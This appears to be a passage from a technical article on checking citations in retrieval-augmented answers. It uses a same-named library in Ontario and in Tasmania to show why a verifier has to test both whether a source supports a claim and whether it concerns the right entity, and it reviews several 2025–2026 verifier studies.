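An agent that relied on a namesake's page could produce the same pattern, since its statements would agree with the cited page and conflict with the Wikipedia article on the right subject. The study did not look for such mix-ups.

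### The two parts of a grounding check

A grounding check can catch a wrong entity only if it tests both whether the source supports the claim and whether the source is about the entity in the question. The table applies both tests to answers about the library in Harrowmere, Ontario.

| Claimed opening date | Source | Supports the date? | Right library? | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1934 | Ontario page | Yes | Yes | Keep the claim |
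| 1911 | Ontario page | No | Yes | Remove it |
| 1911 | Tasmanian page | Yes | No | Remove it |
| 1911 | Passage that names no place | Yes | Unknown | Look for more evidence |

Before checking a claim, the system should restore any identifying details the answer left out. An answer may read "The library opened in 1911" because the question has already mentioned Ontario, but that sentence alone lacks the detail that would reveal a source about the wrong library. The system should compare the full claim, "The public library in Harrowmere, Ontario, opened in 1911", with the passage, the page title and anything else that identifies the subject.

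A strict support test on the full claim might then reject the Tasmanian page without a separate identity test. However, it might also reject a page that calls the Ontario library by its old name, the Customs House Library. Entity linking, or comparing records as in sanctions screening, would handle that case better than matching the claim's words.

#### What recent verifiers test

Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, check each name, number and noun phrase in an answer against the retrieved text. One of their measures is called identity alignment:

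Id(s, e) = max(1 if s contains e or e contains s, otherwise 0; word overlap between s and e)

Here s is the phrase from the answer and e is the evidence. If the answer mentions "Harrowmere public library" and the Tasmanian passage contains those words, the score is 1, the maximum. The formula tests whether the names match, so it can't distinguish two libraries with the same name.

The method also removes the strongest evidence, or changes details such as punctuation and capitalization, and measures how much the support weakens. Removing the Tasmanian passage might show that the 1911 date is poorly supported, but a correct date that appears in only one passage would look just as weak. With Llama 2 13B, the method gave a faulty answer a higher risk score than a sound one about 88% of the time, though this figure does not separate out errors caused by namesakes.

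Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, come closer to a two-part check. (This is a different Leung from the one whose team classified RAG errors.) They had eight language models judge 624 pairs of claims and citations, asking separately whether the source was relevant and whether it supported the facts. However, the relevance question covers only whether the source is about the same topic, so a page about the Tasmanian library could pass both tests.

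The benchmark includes deliberate entity errors, which change the person, company or organisation named in the claim but leave the source as it was. A judge can therefore see that the names differ. A namesake's page is harder to catch because the claim and the source use the same name.

The judges rejected about 86% of the most subtly altered claims and nearly all of the most obviously altered ones. Their main weakness was wrongly rejecting claims that the sources did support, at rates from 18.3% to 47.0% depending on the model.

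More expensive models were not reliably better. Claude Opus 4.6 cost about 23 times as much per decision as GPT-5-mini. It had the highest score for factual support, but the differences on that test were within the margin of error, and GPT-5-mini did better on relevance. Both models had helped produce the reference labels, which may have favoured them, although a person reviewed every label.

The labelling instructions in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) address identity more directly. They tell a model with web search that an entity must be correct in the context of both the sentence and the user's instruction, not just real. For the Harrowmere question, the checker would have to consider Ontario, but it could still go wrong if its own search returned the Tasmanian page.

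Even an identity test that works well removes some good claims, in addition to those the support test removes. If the support test wrongly rejects 20% of good claims and the identity test rejects 5% of the rest, 76% remain (0.80 × 0.95). A system could reduce this loss by searching again when a claim fails and removing the claim only if the new evidence does not resolve the failure.
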